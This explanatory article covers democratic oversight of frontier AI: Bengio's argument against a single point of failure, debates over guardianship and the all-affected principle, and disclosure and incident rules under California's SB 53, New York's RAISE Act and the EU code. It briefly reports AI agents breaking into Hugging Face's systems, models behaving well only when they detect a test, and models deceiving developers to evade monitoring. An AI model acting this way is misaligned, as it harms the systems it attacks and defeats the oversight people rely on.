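# Democratic oversight of AI risk: regulators, civil society and the international community

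## What democratic oversight of AI means and who takes part

Democratic oversight of AI means that people outside the companies building the most capable AI systems can find out what those companies are doing, judge it, and change or stop it, and that these overseers answer to the public. Many people support the idea, but they have not agreed on a design. Some would give the task to a national regulator, others to an international body, outside scientists or panels of ordinary citizens. Some people doubt that a new overseer would do more good than harm.

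Yoshua Bengio argued in 2023 that no single body should oversee AI alone. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. He made the argument after the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands of a select few* (2023) described the next four days, when news came that Altman would join Microsoft, the company behind a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff revolted against the board. Altman soon returned to his post. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, observed that four people had made the decision to dismiss him and had explained it only in the vaguest terms.

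### Bengio's single point of failure

Shortly afterwards the Financial Times published Bengio's *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure*. A single point of failure here is one body whose error, corruption or absence would make the whole arrangement fail. Bengio finds a fault in each possible owner of advanced AI. For-profit companies will not fully weigh the harm they do to others, as the oil and gas industry showed with the climate. OpenAI's non-profit structure had not freed it from its investors' influence. Governments could fund or nationalise the laboratories, but might then use AI for war or authoritarian ends. Bengio concludes that AI needs "strong independent and democratic oversight", and that a national regulator should share it with civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business, such as charities and unions), independent academics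 and the international community.

Bengio credits the idea to a "recent paper", most likely *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), his article in the Journal of Democracy. The article is about "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not any human intended them. It proposes that several democracies fund a network of non-profit laboratories to build defensive AI against such systems. The laboratories would share their progress, so that if one lost control of a system, or if democracy collapsed in one member country, the others would have AI of comparable power to respond with. The single point of failure in the article is thus a laboratory or a country far ahead of the rest, a narrower meaning than in the newspaper piece, where the phrase is about who watches the industry. Bengio combined the laboratory proposal with broader oversight in his *Written Statement of Professor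 Yoshua Bengio* (2023) for a US Senate forum on 6 December, which proposes that the laboratories have a board with members from civil society, universities and other countries. The next day Milmo (2023), in *'Guardrails are missing'*, reported in the Guardian that Bengio also wanted independent directors on the boards of AI companies to represent the interests of society.

The Journal of Democracy article also gives a reason to expect shared power to produce better decisions, as well as fairer ones. Bengio compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that uses maximum likelihood, a method that picks the one explanation that best fits the data and ignores the rest. He suggests that democratic decision-making is more like Bayesian inference, which considers every plausible explanation and weights each by its probability. This is an analogy, and he gives no evidence of how democracies and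 dictatorships have handled dangerous technologies. It is also not obvious that a parliament split between two hostile parties weighs explanations in this way.

These texts also do not settle which body prevails when the overseers disagree. The engineering metaphor has a further difficulty, because spare parts make a machine safer only if they break for different reasons. If the regulator, the university and the foreign government all rely on test results that the company itself supplies, one false result misleads all of them.

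Events in 2026 made democratic oversight of AI urgent. In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an investigation of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists this investigation among its sources. Bengio told CBS News that since the Hugging Face incident he has expected things to go wrong sooner (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

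Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made part of Bengio's argument in a September 2026 interview, saying that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He favoured some kind of oversight by a combination of elected governments, which he thought would take years to build. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the exchange scornfully.

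### What the words mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A frontier model may no longer count as one a year later. A developer is a company or other body that trains frontier models. Catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death, very large damage or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Biased hiring software, for instance, does real harm but is not a catastrophic risk in this sense.

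Oversight means that someone other than the developer can find out what the developer is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. Even the first two are hard. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more, and that some new risks may be visible only to people who work close to frontier development. He considers this a democratic problem as well as a technical one. A government that cannot understand what a developer tells it will end up approving the developer's choices.

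An overseer is independent if the party it oversees does not choose, pay, dismiss or silence it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The board is legally separate from the company, but Meta funds it, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* remarks that this puts its independence in question. By the strict definition used here, the board is not independent, even if its members are fair-minded.

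Governments can also threaten regulators' independence. When Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Maroussia Lévesque and Florian Martin-Bariteau objected that the responsible minister would write the rules and then act as "judge, jury and executioner" under them. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2023) reproduces, they ask for regulators that the government of the day cannot pressure. In June 2024, consumer and digital-rights groups made a similar demand of the European Union in a joint letter about the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. According to MLex's *Civil society organizations call for EU's AI national regulators to be independent* (2024), the European Parliament had taken the same position while negotiating the law, but national governments had resisted.

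Oversight is democratic when those who carry it out are answerable, directly or through elected bodies, to the people who bear the consequences. A regulator may be independent of ministers and companies without being answerable to the public, and its independence can make it less answerable. *Non-Majoritarian Regulators in Democratic Systems*, a study of the agencies that enforce competition law, finds that over three decades their work became more technical and less open to public scrutiny. The agencies dealt mainly with courts and businesses and had little contact with civil society.

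Landemore and Tasioulas propose a minimum standard, which they call deliberative accountability: people who make decisions must give reasons for them. OpenAI's board fell short of this standard when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, whether or not the dismissal was justified. But meeting the standard is not enough to make a body democratic if nobody can overrule or replace it.

### One release, four functions

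Oversight involves advice, testing, the power to stop a model, and accountability for how that power is used. People often confuse these in public discussion. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a developer named Northlake plans to release a model, Heron, in June. Its engineers have noticed that Heron is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In March, a panel of university scientists reads Northlake's summary of the model and recommends a three-month delay so that hospitals and banks can repair their systems first. The recommendation is advice, so Northlake can still release Heron in June.

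In April an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests developers' models, has access to Heron for three weeks and sets it to attack copies of 40 real computer networks. Heron breaks into 12 of them. The panel can now support its worry with a figure that Northlake's customers and the government will find harder to dismiss, but the evaluator has no authority over the release.

In May the national regulator reads the evaluator's findings and orders Northlake to hold Heron back until the model no longer completes such attacks, with heavy fines if the company disobeys. Bengio asked the Senate for a stronger version of this power. He wrote that governments should be able to stop the development of an advanced model as well as its release, and that the developer should have to show beforehand that the model is safe, as a drug company must with a new medicine. He also mentioned a proposal for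 a one-way off-switch that the regulator could trigger. Under such a regime, the regulator would not need the 12 break-ins to block Heron, because Northlake could not release the model without convincing evidence that it was safe.

In June, Northlake sues, and a court asks the regulator for its legal grounds. A parliamentary committee summons the head of the agency and asks why she stopped Heron when a rival's similar model went on sale in February. If her answers are poor, parliament can change the law or reduce her powers, and voters can elect a different parliament at the next election. She is also answerable for decisions not to act, so she would face the same questions if she had let Heron through and a hospital network had then gone down.

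A government that promises "independent testing" has not said whether anyone can block a model's release because of the results. More ambitious proposals can leave the same gap. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks the public will bear*, an opinion piece written after the US midterm elections of November 2026, reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an agency in the style of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to evaluate frontier models before release. This description leaves unclear whether the agency could refuse approval, as the FDA can, or only evaluate models. A regulator that could stop any model without having to explain its decisions would itself be a single point of failure, because a minister with a grudge or a well-connected company could influence it.

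### The participants

Bengio's list names a regulator, civil society, academics and the international community. The Heron case needed several others.

| Participant | What it can do that the others cannot |
|---|---|
| Developers | Change the model itself, and watch it during training, before outsiders know that it exists |
| Evaluators | Apply the same specialist tests to the unreleased models of rival developers |
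| Regulators | Give a particular company a binding order at short notice |
| Legislatures | Create a regulator's powers and budget, and take them away |
| Courts | Strike down an unlawful order, and award damages to people whom a model has harmed |
| Academics | Pursue questions that no company or ministry has asked, and publish the methods for others to check |
| Civil society | Organise people who share a grievance, and press it after officials have lost interest |
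| Citizens | Vote a government out, and say with authority which risks they are willing to bear |
| Other states | Act when the developer's home government will not, through conditions on sales in their own markets or through treaties |

Some organisations have two roles. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the government and also tests models as an evaluator does. Others can lose the independence that made them useful. An academic whose laboratory depends on a developer's grant may hesitate to ask awkward questions. Citizens can also do more than vote. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly influence how fast frontier AI develops. Its members would be chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate, and it would be independent of both national governments and the companies.

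### Access to AI and power over AI

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase. The first is democratising the use of AI, as when Microsoft promises to make the technology accessible to all. The second is democratising its development. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages. The third is democratising profits. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would commit to giving away a meaningful part of its profits if they ever passed a threshold such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The fourth is democratising governance, which means giving more of the people whom AI affects influence over decisions about its use, development and profits. Companies that speak of "democratising AI" usually don't mean this fourth sense.

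Governance can conflict with the other three, because the public may prefer less access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A community might well decide to restrict the tool to licensed users and distribute the medicines widely. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, and suggest that anyone who only means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

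Researchers use the word "democratisation" no more carefully than companies do. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that use the term explicitly. It found that 75 per cent of them give no goal for democratisation, and 59 per cent do not explain how it would happen. Where the papers do give a goal, it is mainly wider access and use, particularly for people without expertise. The overall pattern is clear, though the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because one person did the labelling.

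The conflict is sharpest over open models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio told the Senate that once a very advanced model is open, copies will be on countless machines, nobody will be able to tell a government where they are, and the possibility of democratic oversight will shrink drastically. He wants a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether to open such a model. Yet he warns in his Journal of Democracy article that licences and limits on open distribution could leave a handful of laboratories with "dangerously excessive power". These positions are compatible only if the few laboratories that keep access are under public control, so he treats their governance as a crucial part of his plan.

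Some developers have consulted the public directly. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, gathered the views of around 1,000 Americans on the principles that should guide Claude. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an initial step and sets out a scale of "Democracy Levels" for measuring further ones. The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes citizen deliberation, is less impressed by such exercises and points out that OpenAI's comparable programme was purely advisory. Obsolete adds that the companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether anyone should build it.

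The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, rejects the participatory approach more broadly because he considers it resource-intensive and morally short-sighted. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that already govern more democratic.

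## The case for independent and democratic oversight, and the case against

Four arguments support outside oversight of frontier AI. They are based on the rights of people at risk, the incentives of developers, the concentration of power, and the errors that any single check will make. They do not all support the same kind of overseer. For example, a person could accept that developers need oversight but want engineers to provide it, with little input from voters.

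### The people at risk

The argument from fairness runs as follows:

1. People should be able to influence a decision that exposes them to serious harm.
2. The release of a frontier model can expose people all over the world to serious harm.
3. Therefore people all over the world should be able to influence the decision to release it.

The case for democratic oversight starts from a version of the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision some influence over it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the earth. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but people abroad have no democratic means of influencing him. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970 and thought it probably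 the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it could give foreigners a claim to vote. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

In his 2007 article "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, democracies should in principle "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, reconstructs the reasoning. Nobody can say whom a decision actually affects until someone has made it. If the regulator holds back Heron, the hypothetical model that can break into computer networks, its developer's customers lose a useful tool. If she allows it, hospitals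 may lose their networks. Both groups have a stake before she decides, so the principle must cover everyone the decision could possibly affect. But any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, so almost every decision could possibly affect everyone.

Lagerspetz objects that people wanted to use the principle to decide who belongs in which electorate, but Goodin's version leaves no boundaries to draw. It also allows outsiders to outvote the people with most at stake. Suppose a decision matters to 1,000 people and a million others vote on it too. Goodin answers that people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters have prejudices, and opinions about how their neighbours should live. Even if the million outsiders did vote at random, the gap between their two sides would have a standard deviation of 1,000 votes,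 so the 1,000 affected people would lose about 16% of the time even if they all agreed.

In *Defining the demos*, Ben Saunders would limit what a group may do instead of enlarging the group. An individual may run her own life as long as she does not harm others, and a country could be held to the same limit. For AI, this would mean a rule against releasing dangerous models, with no need to consult the world.

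Under such a rule, someone must still decide how much risk counts as an injury, and it would be odd to leave that decision to the party creating the risk. A much weaker form of the all-affected principle than Goodin's can help here. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote, through a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. The principle can also serve as an early warning that people with a great deal at stake have no influence.

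*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that advocates of global democracy do not specify what is wrong with being affected. A new bakery that takes customers from an old one affects it without wronging it. This is a good objection to the general principle, but it largely does not apply to catastrophic risk, because exposing people to a risk of death without asking them is a recognisable wrong. Goodin's fallback, that countries compensate the outsiders they harm, also fails for catastrophic risk, because nobody can compensate the dead. His later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) makes the more practical suggestion that distant people could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide subjects between levels of government. An international body confined to catastrophic risk would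 fit this model.

### Profit for some, harm for others

Another argument concerns incentives and would hold even if nobody had a right to be consulted:

1. A developer gains by releasing a model early.
2. If the model causes a catastrophe, other people bear most of the harm.
3. Those who gain from a risk and do not bear its full cost tend to take too much of it.
4. Therefore someone other than the developer should judge the risk, and be able to stop the release.

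Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio applies the term to AI and compares developers to the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. He mistakenly places thalidomide before the creation of the US Food and Drug Administration. One of the agency's reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the American market, which would have been a better example for his argument. Bengio also argues that when a risk is very uncertain, even developers who are not greedy can easily convince themselves that they will solve the problem in time.

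The threat of lawsuits may not be enough to deter a company from releasing a dangerous model. For example, a hypothetical company worth $500 billion could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model six months early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but courts cannot take more than the company is worth, so its owners face an expected loss of only $5 billion. Releasing early is therefore profitable for them, even though the expected damage to the public is more than twice the company's gain.

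An economist could reply that the benefits of AI also spill over to others. A developer whose model finds a new medicine will capture only part of its value, so the developer may invest less and move more slowly than the public would like. If the problem is that developers don't pay for the harm they cause, a government could require them to buy insurance and leave the rest to the market.

Oversight is still needed when developers are insured, because an insurer has to estimate the risk and the developer holds most of the evidence. An insurer that has to take the developer's word is no better placed than a regulator that has to do the same. The point about benefits is harder to answer, and it undermines any assumption that oversight should always slow developers down. But it does not make the developer a good judge of the balance between benefits and harms, because a company that ignores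 harm to outsiders has no more reason to count benefits to them.

### The concentration of power

The third argument would apply even to a developer that never had an accident:

1. Whoever controls very capable AI gains great power over other people.
2. People whose power nobody can check are likely to abuse it.
3. Therefore those who control very capable AI should answer to people whom they do not control.

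In his Journal of Democracy article, Bengio describes the extreme form of the danger, in which a few individuals in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history. How far this applies depends on how capable AI becomes and whether rival developers keep each other in check.

One objection is that oversight may simply move power to the state, which already has an army and a police force. Bengio himself warns that governments could use AI to strengthen their control through cameras, monitoring of online conversations, automated policing and weapons.

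Events in 2026 gave the objection some support, suggesting that a power to punish developers for recklessness could also be used to punish them for caution. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that President Trump threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, had quietly opened an inquiry into the industry. Trump then appointed the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to a "Super Intelligence Force" that would manage the government's relations with the companies he was investigating.

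One reply is to oversee the state as well. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets three conditions for a government's own use of AI. Citizens must know which systems it uses, validly enacted laws must govern them, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise them. He takes this last idea from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate "control" branch of government. Public registers of government AI systems, such as those of Helsinki and Amsterdam, partly meet the first condition. The conditions are harder to apply to secret work, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that the data-protection laws of Brazil and the European Union make exceptions for national security and defence. His proposal therefore works better for a welfare office than for an intelligence agency, where abuse of very capable AI would be most dangerous.

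### Several checks instead of one

Bengio's warning about a single point of failure rests on a claim about error:

1. Any check will sometimes pass a dangerous model.
2. Checks that fail for different reasons will seldom all fail on the same model.
3. Therefore several independent checks will let fewer dangerous models through than one.

How much several evaluators improve on one depends on how independent their mistakes are. Nobody has measured the real error rates, but suppose, for illustration, that a government laboratory, a university team and a private evaluator each examine every model and each miss 20 per cent of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that all three miss a dangerous model is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in every 1,000 dangerous models.

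If half of each check's misses come from one shared cause, such as a common funder, all three checks miss the same 10 per cent of dangerous models. Each check must then independently miss about 11.1 per cent of the other 90 per cent to bring its total miss rate to 20 per cent. The probability that all three miss a dangerous model is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 0.101, so the number that get through rises from 8 in 1,000 to 101. Adding a fourth check with the same funder would reduce this only to 100, so changing who pays the existing evaluators would do far more good than paying for another one.

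A shared funder could realistically bias all three teams. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported more honestly once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. But separate funding would not remove every shared source of error. All three teams might use the same flawed test, or the model might behave well whenever it detects a test.

More checks also block more safe models. Suppose there are three checks, each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe models independently of the others, and any one can veto a release. A safe model then passes all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, so about 14 per cent of safe models are blocked. Requiring two checks to agree before they can stop a model would block fewer safe models but let more dangerous ones through.

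| Arrangement | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 5% |
| Three independent checks, each with a veto | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three independent checks, two of which must agree to stop a model | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three checks, each with a veto, half of whose misses share one cause | 10.1% | 14.3% |

The last row assumes that the checks still wrongly reject safe models independently of one another. This arrangement lets through about as many dangerous models as the two-out-of-three rule but blocks about twenty times as many safe ones. Developers therefore have reason to complain about overlapping reviewers with the same blind spots.

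Whether every check should have a veto depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and that a single check lets 2 of them through and blocks about 50 safe models. Three checks, each with a veto, let through almost no dangerous models but block about 141 safe ones. Catching each additional dangerous model therefore means blocking about 48 more safe ones. That is well worth doing if the dangerous model could start an epidemic, but unreasonable if it could only write offensive jokes. Blocking a model would usually only delay it, since most blocked models would reach the market later, after changes or an appeal.

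The calculation supports vetoes for catastrophic risks and lighter rules for everything else. But it doesn't account for the possibility that reviewers will take less care when they know two other teams will look at the model, which would raise the 20 per cent figure.

### Rule by the competent

Three panels of incorruptible engineers would satisfy the arguments about profit and error. The case for leaving such people in charge goes back to Plato. Dahl called it guardianship, meaning rule by a minority on the ground that it is more competent to govern than the public. He examined it in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) because he thought the United States already practised it. A small number of officials and strategists made decisions that could kill millions, and most voters understood little about those decisions.

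There is a serious case for guardianship, which means leaving decisions to experts. Few people would let passengers vote on how to land an aeroplane. Frontier AI is at least as hard for voters to follow as nuclear strategy, it changes within months, and a confident but mistaken majority could ban something harmless or allow something lethal. If the stakes are as high as supporters of oversight believe, that seems a reason to keep amateurs away from the decision.

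Dahl answered that, to deserve their power, guardians would need technical knowledge, a better understanding than other people of what is good for the community, and a reliable desire to pursue it. Experts may well have the technical knowledge, but training in physics or strategy does not provide the other two. A weapons scientist has no special knowledge of moral questions such as whether to threaten a city or how much risk of war to accept to deter an enemy. The public also could not be confident that guardians would stay virtuous once nobody could remove them. Dahl accepted that citizens must delegate a great deal to experts, as patients do to surgeons, but he objected to giving up final control.

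Similarly, an evaluator can establish through testing that the Heron model breaks into 12 of 40 networks, but not whether hospital patients should bear that risk so that programmers can work faster.

Dahl's answer removes the experts' claim to superior moral authority, but it does not show that voters will judge well. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that citizens can learn enough if they sit on bodies with a legal mandate, a limited task and testimony from competing experts. He adds that if there is only one set of experts, they may take over the body they are supposed to inform. The power to dismiss their guardians protects citizens only against mistakes they survive, so control over catastrophic risk has to operate before an AI system's release, through standards that elected legislators impose.

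Those who would rather leave decisions to the industry cannot easily answer Dahl by arguing that experts are more competent than the public, because developers' executives are also guardians, and the public did not choose them.

### Himmelreich's objection

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) is the most direct attack on public participation. It opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich raises five objections. One is that the demand rests on weak grounds because it does not answer to any need for legitimation. A government must show that it has the right to coerce people, but it is less clear that a company must show that it has the right to choose a product's design. He also argues that wide participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing structures of government, and that it takes resources,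 which leads to injustices. For example, a lobbyist can spend all week at hearings that a night nurse has no time to attend. Finally, he calls the demand morally short-sighted because the public can overlook moral problems and create new ones.

Himmelreich also points out that AI spreads easily across borders, so the society it affects is the whole world. Anyone who wants everyone affected to take part therefore faces Goodin's problem again.

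These objections are stronger against mass consultation than against oversight. Requiring a regulator to explain her decisions to an elected committee is compatible with the critic's wish to make existing government more democratic. Whether a new arrangement would be redundant depends on what existing agencies can do. If they have neither the knowledge nor the legal power to stop a dangerous model, it would not duplicate their work. The objection about legitimation is weakest for catastrophic risk, because endangering people who never bought a developer's product is closer to governing them than to selling to them.

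*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions that seem plausible at first. It also acknowledges that people still disagree about what democratising AI means, which may explain why the two sides often argue about different things. For example, a critic of citizens' assemblies need not disagree with a defender of parliamentary control.

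### Freedom, delay and the lead

Other opponents worry more about the reach of government than about incompetent voters. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* criticises an OpenAI white paper for proposing large-scale regulation, subsidies and redistribution. It cites the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who warned that democracies could slide into a gentle despotism in which the state treats citizens like schoolchildren. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises a "homogenizing" idea of democracy, whose supporters look for the majority's true values and then push minorities to conform to them.

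An overseer confined to catastrophic risk does not need a view on how people should live, because people of every religion and none would prefer to survive. The fear that an overseer will impose its values is more reasonable if its remit can grow, so that an agency created to prevent epidemics ends up deciding which political opinions a chatbot may express.

Libertarians object, more basically, that a developer owns its models and the state should do no more than protect property. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that AI systems often contain open-source work, technology that began with public subsidies, and data that developers acquired unjustly. The same is true of many ordinary products, so this reply may also weaken ownership claims over them. A simpler reply is that owning something does not include a right to endanger other people with it.

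A stronger objection is that oversight could delay the benefits of AI. Austin quotes Altman, who in 2026 contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's stricter one by saying that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for people's freedom to use it as they choose. Austin thinks that most people would refuse this trade, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans would support independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But Altman's position can be defended by comparison with cars. Societies accept road deaths for the sake of cars, and banning them would also kill people by keeping ambulances off the road. This comparison is weaker for a catastrophe that nobody can learn from afterwards. The comparison also gives some support to democratic oversight, since legislatures, rather than car manufacturers, set speed limits.

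Bengio concedes that slowing down could forfeit extraordinary benefits, but thinks it better to find a cure for cancer a little later than to risk everyone's death. People who would die of cancer in the meantime may disagree. Suppose, for example, that delaying AI-assisted medicine by a year would lead to a million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Bengio cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. If that were right, the delay would need to remove only one four-hundredth of the risk. The survey did not measure how much of the risk a year's delay would remove, and it might remove none if developers used the year only to build larger models.

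Delay in one country may also hand the lead to another. Austin quotes an FTC official who said in 2026, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." SI stands for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Bengio takes the worry about China seriously, because he would not want an authoritarian government to dominate the technology. But he replies that an AI beyond human control would threaten people in every country, so the United States and China have an interest in each other's safety. He admits that leaders may still fear a rival's supremacy more, because that danger is familiar and loss of control seems speculative. The strength of his reply therefore depends on how likely competing states are to reach an agreement.

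Altman and the FTC official raise different problems for democratic oversight. Altman answers to his company, so a law could overrule him. The official works for an elected president who wants to move faster on AI. Voters can replace that president, but until they do, a democratic government may weaken safeguards that polls suggest voters want.

### Democratic legitimacy beyond the nation

The all-affected principle applies across borders, where there is no world electorate to vote anyone out. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal ask whether any governance at that level could count as democratic. They reject judging global governance only by its results. Preventing a catastrophe would be a good result, but an institution could do so by carrying out an agenda that the people affected had no part in setting. They argue that AI governance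 is democratic only if the people whom AI affects decide its goals together.

By this standard, global institutions start with a deficit, because citizens can hardly follow, let alone influence, decisions made several levels above their daily lives. Political theorists have often hoped that charities and campaign groups would make up for this deficit by representing people and watching those in power. Erman and Furendal observe that in AI, the most prominent participants from outside government are technology companies. The companies have what the two theorists call epistemic authority, because officials rely on their knowledge, and market authority, because they control so much investment. Campaign groups have moral authority, which comes from the causes they serve.

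None of this gives anyone the right to decide for other people. Erman and Furendal reserve the term "democratic agents" for those authorised to make decisions on others' behalf. The authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when their governments appoint the European Commission. A company in a treaty negotiation represents only itself. It could at best be an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as openness and accountability through its conduct, provided that its commitments are more than public relations. Publishing every test result would still not give it a mandate from the people at risk.

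Erman and Furendal do see a route to legitimate oversight across borders. States can delegate authority, as they did when the Geneva Conventions gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. A scientific body or a civil-society organisation could receive a similar mandate for AI. But a government can pass on only the authority it has. If the mandate came partly from states that hold no free elections, the citizens of those states would have had no democratic say in it. An inspectorate agreed between the United States and China would therefore fall short of Erman and Furendal's standard, even if it made everyone safer.

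## How overseers find out what developers are doing

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. The company may publish its safety rules and test results, report incidents to an authority or answer that authority's questions, and its employees sometimes speak out.

Three sets of rules govern what the largest developers must disclose. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares much of California's wording. In the EU, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it describes how to meet duties in the EU's AI Act that bind companies whether or not they sign.

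### Published safety frameworks

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they identify catastrophic risks, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

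A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but the developer decides what the framework promises. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise to spend 500 hours testing each model. The RAISE Act requires slightly more than California's law: the framework must describe in detail how the developer handles each subject, rather than just how it approaches them.

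Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. This duty does not cover a model that the company uses only internally, even if it has shared the model with an outside evaluator. For internal use, both states require a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment the developer has made, every three months or on another agreed or specified schedule. Officials may therefore learn nothing about dangers that the developer has not looked for.

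In Europe, companies that sign the code send their framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore receives more information than American regulators, though the European public may receive less than Californians do.

### Incident reports

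The two American laws define a "critical safety incident" almost identically. It can be harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. It can also be a loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if someone is hurt. Finally, it can be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

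The European code has no such high bar for cyberattacks. A serious cybersecurity breach is enough, even if nobody is injured.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
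| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
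| What the public sees of incidents | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 | Anonymised totals each year from 2028 | No routine publication |

Reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California gives developers 15 days from the day they discover an incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion that one has.

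The American penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million in California. A developer that expected reporting an incident to cost it $50 million in bad publicity, and thought nobody else would find out, would save money by not reporting it in California. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers.

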